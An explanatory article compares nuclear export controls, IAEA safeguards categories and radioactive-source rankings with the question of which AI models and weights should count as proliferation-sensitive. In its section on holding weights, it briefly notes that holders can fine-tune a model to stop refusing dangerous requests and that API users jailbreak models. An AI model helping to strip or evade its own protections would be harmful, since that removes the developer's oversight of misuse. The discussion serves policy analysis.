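# Which AI models and weights count as proliferation-sensitive dual-use items

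## What makes an item proliferation-sensitive

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it before. The term is most closely associated with nuclear weapons, where it covers finished bombs and the uranium, plutonium, equipment and know-how a state could use to make them. A proliferation-sensitive item is one whose spread would materially bring a state or group closer to such a capability. Nuclear policymakers have spent more than half a century working out which items fit that description. Governments and AI developers are now trying to make similar distinctions among AI models, because a model that helps a chemist or a network engineer may also help someone who wants to make a chemical weapon or break into a power grid.

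Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use items, which are goods, programs or technology with both civilian uses and military or other seriously harmful ones. A power reactor also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, deals with this through a bargain. According to the *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty undertake not to pass weapons to anyone or help others build them. The remaining parties undertake not to acquire them and to accept inspection. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to help one another trade in it. A blanket ban on nuclear exports would therefore conflict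 with the treaty, so suppliers have to decide which sales to allow, to whom and on what conditions.

### Lists, licences and control parameters

Governments use control lists to name the goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence, meaning the government's permission for a transfer. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "technology" narrowly, as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using goods or software. This information can take forms such as blueprints, formulae, algorithms and manuals. Listing an item gives officials a chance to look at the buyer and the stated use before the item leaves the country, but does not in itself ban the export.

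An entry usually contains a control parameter, the measurable property that decides whether an item falls under it. The EU's dual-use list shows how precise these parameters can be. It already covered chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the version that took effect on 20 November 2026 adds chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their maker designed them for data centres and their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the performance score divided by the area of the relevant logic dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scores 3,000 with 500 square millimetres of such dies has a density of 6 and needs a licence. A chip with the same score and 600 square millimetres of dies has a density of 5, which puts it outside the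 new band.

Some controls depend on an item's purpose rather than a numerical threshold. For example, *Exporting items on the ‘Trigger List’*, guidance for nuclear exporters from the British licensing office, the Export Control Joint Unit, counts nuclear-grade graphite as a Trigger List item only if it is for use in a nuclear reactor. Purpose is harder to check than mass or area because much of the evidence for it is the exporter's and the buyer's own paperwork.

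Countries that make the same goods try to keep their control lists alike so that a buyer refused in one country can't buy the goods in another. Four groups of states do most of the coordination. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods generally. Members agree on each list by consensus and then put it into their own law.

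The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its Trigger List covers nuclear material, as well as reactors, reprocessing plants and other equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Its dual-use list covers equipment and materials that have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive. The Trigger List's name goes back to a memorandum that exporting states sent to the IAEA in 1974. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), the memorandum became known by that name because exporting anything on it "triggers" IAEA safeguards.

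### Safeguards, physical protection and export control

That link between exports and inspections is one reason newcomers often confuse nuclear safeguards, physical protection and export control. All three may apply to the same kilogram of uranium, but they guard against different people, and different bodies operate them.

Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect cheating by governments. IAEA inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material and look for diversion. Under the agreements that most states without nuclear weapons have signed, diversion means removing material from peaceful activities to make explosive devices or, in the IAEA glossary's words, "for purposes unknown". Inspectors who find material missing therefore do not have to prove that the state meant to build a bomb. They also look for undeclared material and for misuse of declared plants, such as secretly making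 plutonium in an inspected reactor. Safeguards do not physically prevent these violations but deter them through the risk of early detection, which the agency promises with credible assurance rather than certainty.

Physical protection is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. It relies on guards, vaults, alarms and criminal law, and the state that holds the material is responsible for it. The main treaty dates from 1979 and came into force in 1987. Its parties must protect civil nuclear material during international transport, make certain acts crimes, and cooperate when someone steals material or credibly threatens to, according to the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) and its Amendment*. The IAEA has a smaller role here than in safeguards. The *Nuclear Security Primer* (2014), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the agency's founding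 Statute does not specifically mention physical protection or security.

National governments use export controls to decide, before any transfer, who may receive which items. The IAEA publishes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines when member states ask it to, but it does not belong to the group or take part in its meetings.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used "domestic safeguards" for a programme against theft and sabotage, and the NRC's *Domestic Safeguards* page names physical protection as one of its two components. The Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches criteria for levels of physical protection to its export guidelines. AI developers often use "safeguards" in another sense, for the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks around a model. "Model protections" is a safer name for these, because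 they don't involve inspectors or accounting for nuclear material.

### What a model is, and what it means to hold one

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them. During training, a computer works through a great many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to a target. For a language model, the examples are text split into trillions of small units called tokens, and the target is usually the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

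Running a model, or inference, means passing an input such as a question through the finished weights to get an output, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on new data, for example on text in a language that the original data barely covered. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that adapting a model in such ways typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch.

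A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. A chat website does the same for people who do not write software. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through the servers of the developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are public. A developer may also choose an arrangement in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

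Someone who holds the weights can do several things that an API customer cannot. The ability to alter the model matters most for misuse. A holder can fine-tune the model for any purpose, merge it with another model, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A holder can also run the model on private or rented machines, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. This privacy is useful to a hospital with confidential records, but also to someone who wants to conceal misuse. Finally, a holder can pass on copies. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could later withdraw the file. Deleting weights from a popular website doesn't remove the copies that people have already made. Khawam (2026) also notes, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight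 Models*, that developers lose control over weights once they publish them.

API customers can also do harm. Some use cleverly worded prompts to talk a model out of its refusals (jailbreaking), and some developers sell fine-tuning through the API. But the developer can log requests, block some of them, close the account or withdraw the model. Someone with their own copy of the weights escapes these controls, but doesn't always have a more capable model. A customer of the strongest closed model may well have more capability than someone who owns a complete copy of a weak one.

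Someone who holds a model's weights may still be unable to use them. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires many specialised chips, because two terabytes is far more than any one of them holds in memory. Holders can shrink a model by storing its weights at lower precision or removing some of them, though this usually reduces quality. NTIA observed that users of large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Authorities can approach the operators of those centres even after the weights are published, but a small model that runs on a laptop involves no such intermediary.

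### Three questions for any classification

A rule that classifies an item as sensitive, whether a metal or a file, must specify the item, the measurable property that makes it sensitive, and the act that triggers the control.

Suppose a British company wants to send reactor fuel to a power station in a country without nuclear weapons. The act is export, and the item is uranium, which is on the Trigger List. The relevant properties are its isotopic composition and mass. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want close to 90%. The company's application must therefore give the net weight of each isotope. The IAEA's unit for amounts is the significant quantity, roughly how much of a material could be enough for one explosive device.

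Before the fuel can leave, the Export Control Joint Unit confirms that it is on the list and needs a licence. Energy department officials then ask the receiving government for formal assurances that nobody will use the uranium in a weapon, that nuclear material on its territory has proper physical protection, that a safeguards agreement covers the fuel, and that the fuel will not go on to another country without British consent. Exporters should allow four months for this. If the uranium originally came from a third country, that country must also consent. The shipment is therefore subject to export control before it leaves and physical protection during the journey, and safeguards inspectors account for it on arrival.

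For a closed model with two trillion weights, stored on its developer's servers, regulators must first decide whether the item is the file of weights, the code that runs it, the training method, or the service that customers pay for. A rule that covers only the file would not restrict a foreign customer who gets much of the benefit through the service without ever receiving the file.

The property that makes a model sensitive is even harder to identify, because nothing about a weights file corresponds to an isotope weight. Anyone who holds the weights can count them, and a developer can record how much compute it used, but both figures are only proxies for danger. Tests of what the model can do come closer to measuring danger but are much harder to run well. A dangerous ability may also add little risk if people can already get it elsewhere. The risk that a release adds beyond what existing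 models, tools and information allow is called marginal risk. NTIA built its analysis of open weights around marginal risk, but warned that the presence of one unsafe model is no reason to release another.

Uranium has to be physically moved across a border, but a model can reach foreigners in several ways. Its weights can be copied to a server abroad or released for public download, the company that owns them can come under foreign ownership, or people abroad can query the model while its weights stay where they are. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as export is less clear for a model than for an ingot of gallium. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China's draft rules of October 2026 cover items including weights and source code, set criteria that include a size of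 at least two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten, and treat deploying a covered model overseas as an export.

No treaty or international control list yet defines a proliferation-sensitive AI model, so the phrase is an analytical term without legal force. The EU's list is a reasonable, if indirect, place to check because it incorporates the decisions of all four supplier groups. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) names advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, heat-resistant ceramics and compressor technology for gas turbines among the latest additions, but no models. The supplier groups' consensus rule may partly explain why newer technologies reach the lists slowly. National Law Review describes a 2024 European Commission white paper that referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement.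 The EU has since added some entries without waiting for agreement there.

National rules are not much more settled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export measure that the United States never enforced. China's proposal is still a draft, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) places it under the country's technology-trade law rather than its dual-use regime.

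## How nuclear safeguards rank materials

Civil nuclear programmes handle far more uranium than IAEA inspectors could watch with equal care. *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, by Bragin, Carlson and Leslie, cites the agency's instruction for dealing with this, which is to concentrate on material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made". The instruction comes from INFCIRC/153, the 1972 document that sets out the standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To follow it, the IAEA needs a ranking, which combines legal definitions of nuclear material, categories based on how much work separates a material from a bomb, and amounts and times for planning inspections. Radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, have their own ranking, and nuclear equipment and secret knowledge fall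 under other controls.

### Source material and special fissionable material

The IAEA's Statute, approved in 1956, divides nuclear material into source material and special fissionable material. Source material is natural uranium, thorium, and depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. It includes metals, alloys and chemical compounds of these. Under INFCIRC/153, ore does not count as source material, but the concentrate that mills produce from it does. Special fissionable material is plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233, and anything that contains one of these.

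The division depends on which atoms can sustain a chain reaction. In fission, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, but only fast neutrons can split uranium-238, which makes up 99.3% of natural uranium. Natural uranium and thorium are therefore raw materials for a weapon. An enrichment plant can raise the share of uranium-235. A reactor can turn uranium-238 into plutonium-239, because a nucleus that captures a neutron becomes plutonium after two radioactive decays. Thorium-232 becomes uranium-233 in the same way. Special fissionable material has already been through part of this difficult processing.

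The IAEA's Board of Governors can add materials to either of the Statute's definitions, but under INFCIRC/153 an addition binds a state only if that state accepts it. The definitions don't cover neptunium or americium, although both form in reactors and the IAEA's 2022 glossary describes americium's isotopes as possibly usable in an explosive device. The agency therefore monitors separated stocks of both elements under a scheme with the states concerned.

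### Direct-use and indirect-use material

A second set of categories ranks material by its usefulness for weapons. Direct-use material can be made into a nuclear explosive device without transmutation (turning one isotope into another, usually in a reactor) or further enrichment. It comprises uranium-233, high-enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), and plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238. All other nuclear material (natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, and thorium) is indirect-use material.

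These categories do not correspond to the Statute's. Ordinary power-reactor fuel, at 3 to 5% uranium-235, is special fissionable material because it is enriched, but it is indirect-use material because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further.

"Direct" is also slightly misleading. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel counts as direct-use material, although nobody could use it before separating it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. The category depends only on whether the isotopes still need changing. It is divided into irradiated and unirradiated material. Irradiated material contains "substantial amounts of fission products", the radioactive fragments of split atoms, so it takes more time and effort to convert. Bragin and colleagues noted that the agency had put no number on "substantial". Because the radiation dies away over the years, old spent fuel could become easier to divert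 and process while remaining in the same category.

For uranium, the category depends on the share of uranium-235. The lower that share, the more uranium a weapon would need. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) puts commercial fuel below the level at which an explosive chain reaction is possible. Just above 6% uranium-235, a reaction becomes possible but would require a prohibitively large mass. That mass shrinks as enrichment rises, and the physics does not change abruptly at 20%.

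The IAEA treats all grades of plutonium alike, though it could have graded plutonium by isotope too. Weapons-grade plutonium contains no more than 7% plutonium-240, while the plutonium in power-reactor fuel contains 19% or more. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, which makes a weapon harder to design and less reliable. Bragin and colleagues describe the equal treatment as a policy position, based on the view that a state could in theory build a device from any grade, perhaps with an unpredictable yield.

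The one exception is plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238, an isotope whose decay heat would complicate the design of a weapon. Such plutonium is not direct-use material. Under INFCIRC/153, a state may ask the IAEA to exempt plutonium from safeguards if its plutonium-238 content exceeds 80%, but the exemption is not automatic. If the state later stores or processes the exempt plutonium together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again. States can also request exemptions for other material, such as gram quantities of special fissionable material in instrument sensors.

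### When safeguards start and stop

Full safeguards procedures start when uranium or thorium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant that produced it, or when a state imports such material. Before that point, which includes mining and ore processing, a state has lighter duties, such as telling the IAEA about exports of uranium concentrate to states without nuclear weapons, unless the buyer wants it for a specifically non-nuclear purpose. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, must also report on their mines.

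Safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed in a reactor, has been diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Uranium used in ceramics or alloys can meet the last condition. If material moves abroad, safeguards on it in the sending state end when the receiving state takes over responsibility. Discarded material remains under safeguards as "retained waste" when the state considers recovery impracticable for now but the IAEA's technical conditions are not met.

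### Significant quantities and conversion times

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must notice it. The IAEA judges the amount using the significant quantity, defined as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This figure allows for unavoidable losses during processing and is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

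| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
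| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

The time limits are based on conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimate assumes the state already has the necessary plants, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the rest of the device. It excludes the time for transport to the conversion plant and for final assembly. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) paired these estimates with timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion.

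| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

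These goals apply in full to states where the IAEA has not concluded that all nuclear activity is declared. Where it has, the agency may inspect less often. For example, Bragin and colleagues note that the goal for irradiated direct-use material lengthened from three months to a year. More recent practice tailors inspections further to each state. The 2022 glossary describes plans based on the paths a state could take to acquire material for a weapon, given its plants and technical capabilities.

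### What a sharp line buys and costs

For high-enriched and low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity is based only on the mass of uranium-235, so the total amount of uranium depends on the enrichment. At exactly 20%, one significant quantity is 25 ÷ 0.20 = 125 kg of uranium. At 19.75%, the material is low-enriched, and one significant quantity is 75 ÷ 0.1975, or about 380 kg. This drop of a quarter of a percentage point triples the amount of uranium that can go missing before it counts as one significant quantity, and lengthens the timeliness goal for unirradiated uranium from a month to a year.

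The IAEA also uses a smoother scale, measured in effective kilograms, to decide whether a site is a "facility" with fuller duties. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 5% is 100 × 0.05², or 0.25 effective kilograms. The same mass is 3.9 effective kilograms at 19.75% and 4 at 20%. The scale rises steeply with enrichment but does not jump at any percentage above 1%. Safeguards officials have long used this scale, so a graded rule is possible.

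A sharp threshold still has practical advantages. A laboratory can measure enrichment from a sample, so a buyer, an exporter and an inspector should all reach the same answer. The threshold also gives governments a target when they want to get rid of dangerous material. According to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on uranium-233, operators mix high-enriched uranium with depleted, natural or low-enriched uranium until its enrichment falls below 20%, after which it is legally low-enriched. Reactor designers can also know years in advance which rules their fuel will come under.

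The drawback of a fixed line is that people design up to it. Kemp and colleagues observe that most developers of new reactors that need fuel enriched beyond the usual level favour 19.75%, because more uranium-235 almost always makes a design easier. Over time, users can also mistake an administrative boundary for a physical one. Kemp and colleagues complain that generations of nuclear professionals have read the 20% line as the technical boundary between uranium that can be used in weapons and uranium that can't.

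Enrichment effort is another reason to doubt that material just under the line is far from weapons use. Bragin and colleagues calculated an example in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting with 5,640 kg of natural uranium, a plant needs 3,180 units to reach 3.6% uranium-235, the level of ordinary fuel, 4,510 to reach 19.9%, and 5,000 to reach the 93% typical of weapons. So 64% of the work is complete at 3.6% and 90% at 19.9%, because most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the beginning. Yet the IAEA assigns natural uranium and 19.9% uranium the same conversion time of 3 to 12 months.

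For these reasons, Bragin and colleagues asked whether to add an intermediate category of uranium or move the line. They also considered dividing plutonium into several bands by isotope. But they warned that a new scheme could make the system too rigid just as the agency was trying to give its inspectors more room for judgement.

### Physical protection uses smaller amounts

Physical protection is meant to stop thieves rather than governments, so it has its own categories, with different thresholds. The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* lists the US categories for special nuclear material (SNM).

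| Category | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 in uranium at 20% or more | Uranium-235 in uranium from 10% to below 20% | Uranium-235 in enriched uranium below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Never | Never |
| II | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 1 kg but under 5 kg | 10 kg or more | Never |
| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | Over 1 kg but under 10 kg | 10 kg or more |

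The Category I threshold for plutonium is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity, and the one for high-enriched uranium is a fifth. The numbers differ because they serve different purposes. A significant quantity is the loss that inspectors must be able to detect across a country's accounts over a period, while a protection category determines how well to guard a particular store. It makes sense to set the protection threshold well below the amount needed for a bomb, since a thief might combine several small thefts.

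The NRC adds up different materials held in one place. Its formula for Category I adds the grams of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined grams of uranium-233 and plutonium. A store with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium falls below both single-material thresholds, but its total is 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, above the Category I threshold of 5,000.

These categories also have a line at 10% enrichment, which the IAEA's significant quantities lack, so American rules already treat uranium between 10 and 20% as more sensitive than ordinary fuel. But uranium in this range never rises above Category II, however much of it there is. About 51 kg of uranium at 19.75% contains 10 kg of uranium-235 and falls into Category II, and so does a reactor core with several tonnes of the same material.

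### Are the significant quantities too large?

According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the values to the IAEA in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. Later editions of the glossary kept them.

Cochran, writing for a conference on safeguards after the crises over Iran and North Korea, called the IAEA's values for direct-use material technically indefensible. He repeated an earlier proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to roughly 1 kg. The US Energy Department also uses a lower figure than the IAEA. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, puts it at 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's value, and attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary.

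Moore was responding to a November 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the *Science* authors. Lyman had described the significant quantity as commonly understood to mean roughly enough material for one Nagasaki-type weapon. Moore praised the article but called this reading incorrect, along with the equally common belief that the figure is the minimum needed for a bomb. Under the IAEA's definition, it is a planning figure, so a capable state might be able to build a bomb with less.

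Moore defends the current values largely on financial grounds. If the IAEA halved the plutonium figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states already give the agency too little money for its current work. He does not claim that the present figures are safe. He writes that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon without the loss reaching one significant quantity, there is an arguable "hole" in the system that governments should acknowledge and keep under review. He and the critics differ mainly over whether closing the gap would be worth the cost.

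A smaller figure would also be harder to verify. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium, can never account for all its material exactly. Cochran estimated the normal discrepancy at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. That is half to one significant quantity a year at a pilot-scale plant, and 5–10 at some commercial plants, which are ten times larger. Cutting the significant quantity eightfold would raise the uncertainty at those larger plants to 40–80 a year. The smaller unit would reflect the danger more accurately, but it would not help inspectors find missing plutonium.

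Cochran also objected to the timeliness goals. He found it reasonable to estimate that metal could be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, since metalworkers in the American wartime programme had finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the goal for detecting such a diversion was a month, by which time the parts could be ready. He added that even a month is too short for inspectors to report, for the Board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and for diplomatic pressure to work. On this argument, faster inspections can't make a stock of separated plutonium safe in a country determined to use it.

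### Is uranium just under 20% safely below the line?

A more recent dispute concerns high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which Kemp and colleagues define as uranium containing between 10 and 20% uranium-235. Many designs for small modular reactors need it. Kemp and colleagues trace the 20% line to a series of American decisions, the first of which was more cautious than the later ones. In 1954, after studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was not usable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% was of "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, but only in amounts too small to have that significance.

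The limit on quantity later disappeared. Security rules written after a mid-1960s study exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20%, and in 1979 the NRC adopted 20% as the lower limit for uranium it considered usable in weapons. The reasons are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger because only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts, and because industry expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, which is much more attractive to a bomb-maker. Neither condition holds for the new designs. The US government is funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would contain several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

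They argue that a single such reactor could contain enough material for a weapon, and propose limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12% enrichment. If developers insist on higher enrichment, they recommend moving larger stocks from Category II, where security measures are meant only to detect theft early, to Category I, where they are meant to prevent it. They also ask for a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review.

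The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years without evidence of attempted diversion. It added that turning the fuel into a working explosive would be highly complex, and impossible for some types of fuel. The society objected to the United States changing an international definition on its own, and to a proposed study whose authors had already announced the limit they wanted. It said any change should go through the IAEA. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also doubted the technical case. They argued that a maximum enrichment should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that a lower limit would do real harm to nuclear technology.

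The research-reactor record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kemp and colleagues base their case on quantities that research reactors never held. The society has a stronger objection to the claim in *Science* that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA's table gives 7 to 10 days for high-enriched uranium that is already metal, and only if the rest of the weapon is ready. It gives one to three weeks for oxides and other compounds. But the 3 to 12 months it gives for uranium below 20% would also be wrong for HALEU if a state could use the material without further enrichment. The dispute therefore depends on whether a practical weapon is possible at that enrichment, and the studies that could settle this are largely secret.

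NNSA, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, noted that all the published articles on both sides of the exchange had recommended that it evaluate the risk. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that on 2 January 2025 the agency's head, Jill Hruby, announced that plans for a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were nearly final. Hruby listed reactor type, enrichment, fuel quantity and fuel form as important factors, so a review on those terms would consider more than enrichment. In his November 2025 article, Lyman also called for an international review, based on a newly declassified document from nearly fifty years earlier. In it, the NRC commented on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile content.

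There may still be time to settle the rule before large cores are common. *Nuclear Fuel*, an August 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that estimates of HALEU demand varied and that supply might not meet near-term needs. Lowering the limit will cost much more once companies have built reactors and fuel plants for 19.75% enrichment.

### Why the ranking works at all

Despite these disputes, nuclear material is unusually suited to this kind of control, most basically because its sensitive property is measurable. An inspector can check a sample's enrichment and isotopic composition without trusting the owner. Even tiny traces are informative. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's judgement that confidence in detecting secret high enrichment at a declared plant improved dramatically after 1995, when inspectors began to analyse particles from surfaces near the centrifuges.

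Nuclear material can also be counted. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so a theft leaves a gap in the original store. Accounting is easiest when the material comes in separate items that inspectors can count and identify, such as the fuel assemblies in most reactors. It is harder with powders, liquids and gases. The IAEA uses statistics to handle the remaining uncertainty. In 2001 it planned accounting checks to have a 90% chance of detecting a given diversion where it wanted a high probability of detection, and a 20% chance where a low one was enough. It usually kept the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

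Direct-use material is also hard to make. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and few countries can enrich uranium on a large scale. Bragin and colleagues estimated that a state starting from ordinary low-enriched fuel would need 1.5 to 3 times as long to develop and produce weapons as one that already had high-enriched uranium, and would spend 3 to 15 times as much. Centrifuges have lowered this barrier. Centrifuge plants are much smaller than the earlier gaseous diffusion plants and use far less electricity, so a secret one is difficult to find.

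Most of the world's nuclear material is slow to convert for use in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that natural uranium, ordinary reactor fuel and spent fuel would all take months, which gives inspectors time to notice a diversion. Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in metal form would take little more than a week. For these materials, safety depends less on the timing of inspections than on how few sites hold them and how well those sites are guarded.

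## How radioactive sources are ranked

IAEA safeguards do not cover most of the radioactive material in hospitals and factories. Much of it is in sealed sources, small metal capsules that doctors use to treat cancer and engineers use to find flaws in welds. Caesium-137 and cobalt-60 are among the most common materials in these capsules.

Neither can sustain a chain reaction, so no amount of either can make a nuclear explosive. Their nuclei decay one by one, giving off radiation. Neither is source material or special fissionable material under the IAEA's Statute, so safeguards inspectors do not account for them.

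Radioactive sources need control because the radiation itself can injure people. Someone could hide an unshielded source where others sit or work, or scatter its contents with explosives in a radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb. According to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021), nobody had yet used a dirty bomb. How easily a source could be used in one depends partly on its chemical form. The caesium in irradiators, machines that expose blood or other materials to radiation, is a compressed powder of caesium chloride, which dissolves in water and spreads fairly easily. Cobalt sources, by contrast, are solid metal.

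### From an injury to a number

The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide, ranks sources by how badly they could hurt someone. The ranking is based on the D-value, the activity of a given isotope that could cause "severe deterministic effects" if the source were not under control. Activity is the number of nuclei that decay each second, measured here in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays a second. A deterministic effect, such as a radiation burn, generally appears only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises. It is severe if it kills, threatens life or leaves a permanent injury that reduces quality of life.

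To calculate a D-value, the IAEA starts with how people might be exposed to a lost or stolen source. In one set of scenarios, the source stays whole, and someone carries it in the hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days to weeks in a room with it. In the other set, a fire, an explosion or a person disperses the contents, and people inhale them, swallow them or get them on their skin.

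The IAEA then calculates how much activity would deliver a dangerous dose in each case. The limits include 1 gray to the bone marrow within two days (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue) and, for a source in the hand, 25 gray at a depth of one centimetre. For a source in a pocket, the depth is two centimetres. Experience from an accident at Lilo, in the country of Georgia, indicated that doctors can treat tissue death in a thigh without lasting loss if the 25-gray zone is no deeper than that. The D-value is the lower of the activities calculated for the whole source and the dispersed source.

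The D-value is 0.1 TBq for caesium-137, 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, and 2,000 TBq for tritium, whose radiation is very weak. Dividing a source's activity, A, by the D-value for its isotope gives the ratio A/D, which puts sources of different isotopes on one scale.

| Category | A/D | Activity if caesium-137 | Effect of handling the unprotected source | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | 100 TBq or more | Permanent injury likely after more than a few minutes | Blood irradiators, large radiotherapy sources |
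| 2 | 10 to below 1,000 | 1 to below 100 TBq | Permanent injury possible in minutes to hours | Industrial radiography |
| 3 | 1 to below 10 | 0.1 to below 1 TBq | Permanent injury possible in some hours | High-activity industrial gauges |
| 4 | 0.01 to below 1 | 0.001 to below 0.1 TBq | Permanent injury very unlikely | Bone densitometers |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above the exempt level | Below 0.001 TBq | No permanent injury | Some eye-cancer treatments |

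Only some of these cut-offs come from dose calculations. The cut-off at 1 follows from the definition of D, and the IAEA chose 10 because that much activity could give a life-threatening exposure in a relatively short time. But the cut-off at 10 put generators that use heat from radioactive decay to power remote equipment in the same group as much weaker medical sources. The IAEA therefore added a cut-off at 1,000. It based this cut-off and the one at 0.01 on operating experience, past accidents and professional judgement. The published D-values have only one significant figure, and the IAEA advises regulators against subdividing the categories because finer steps would imply more precision than the method has.

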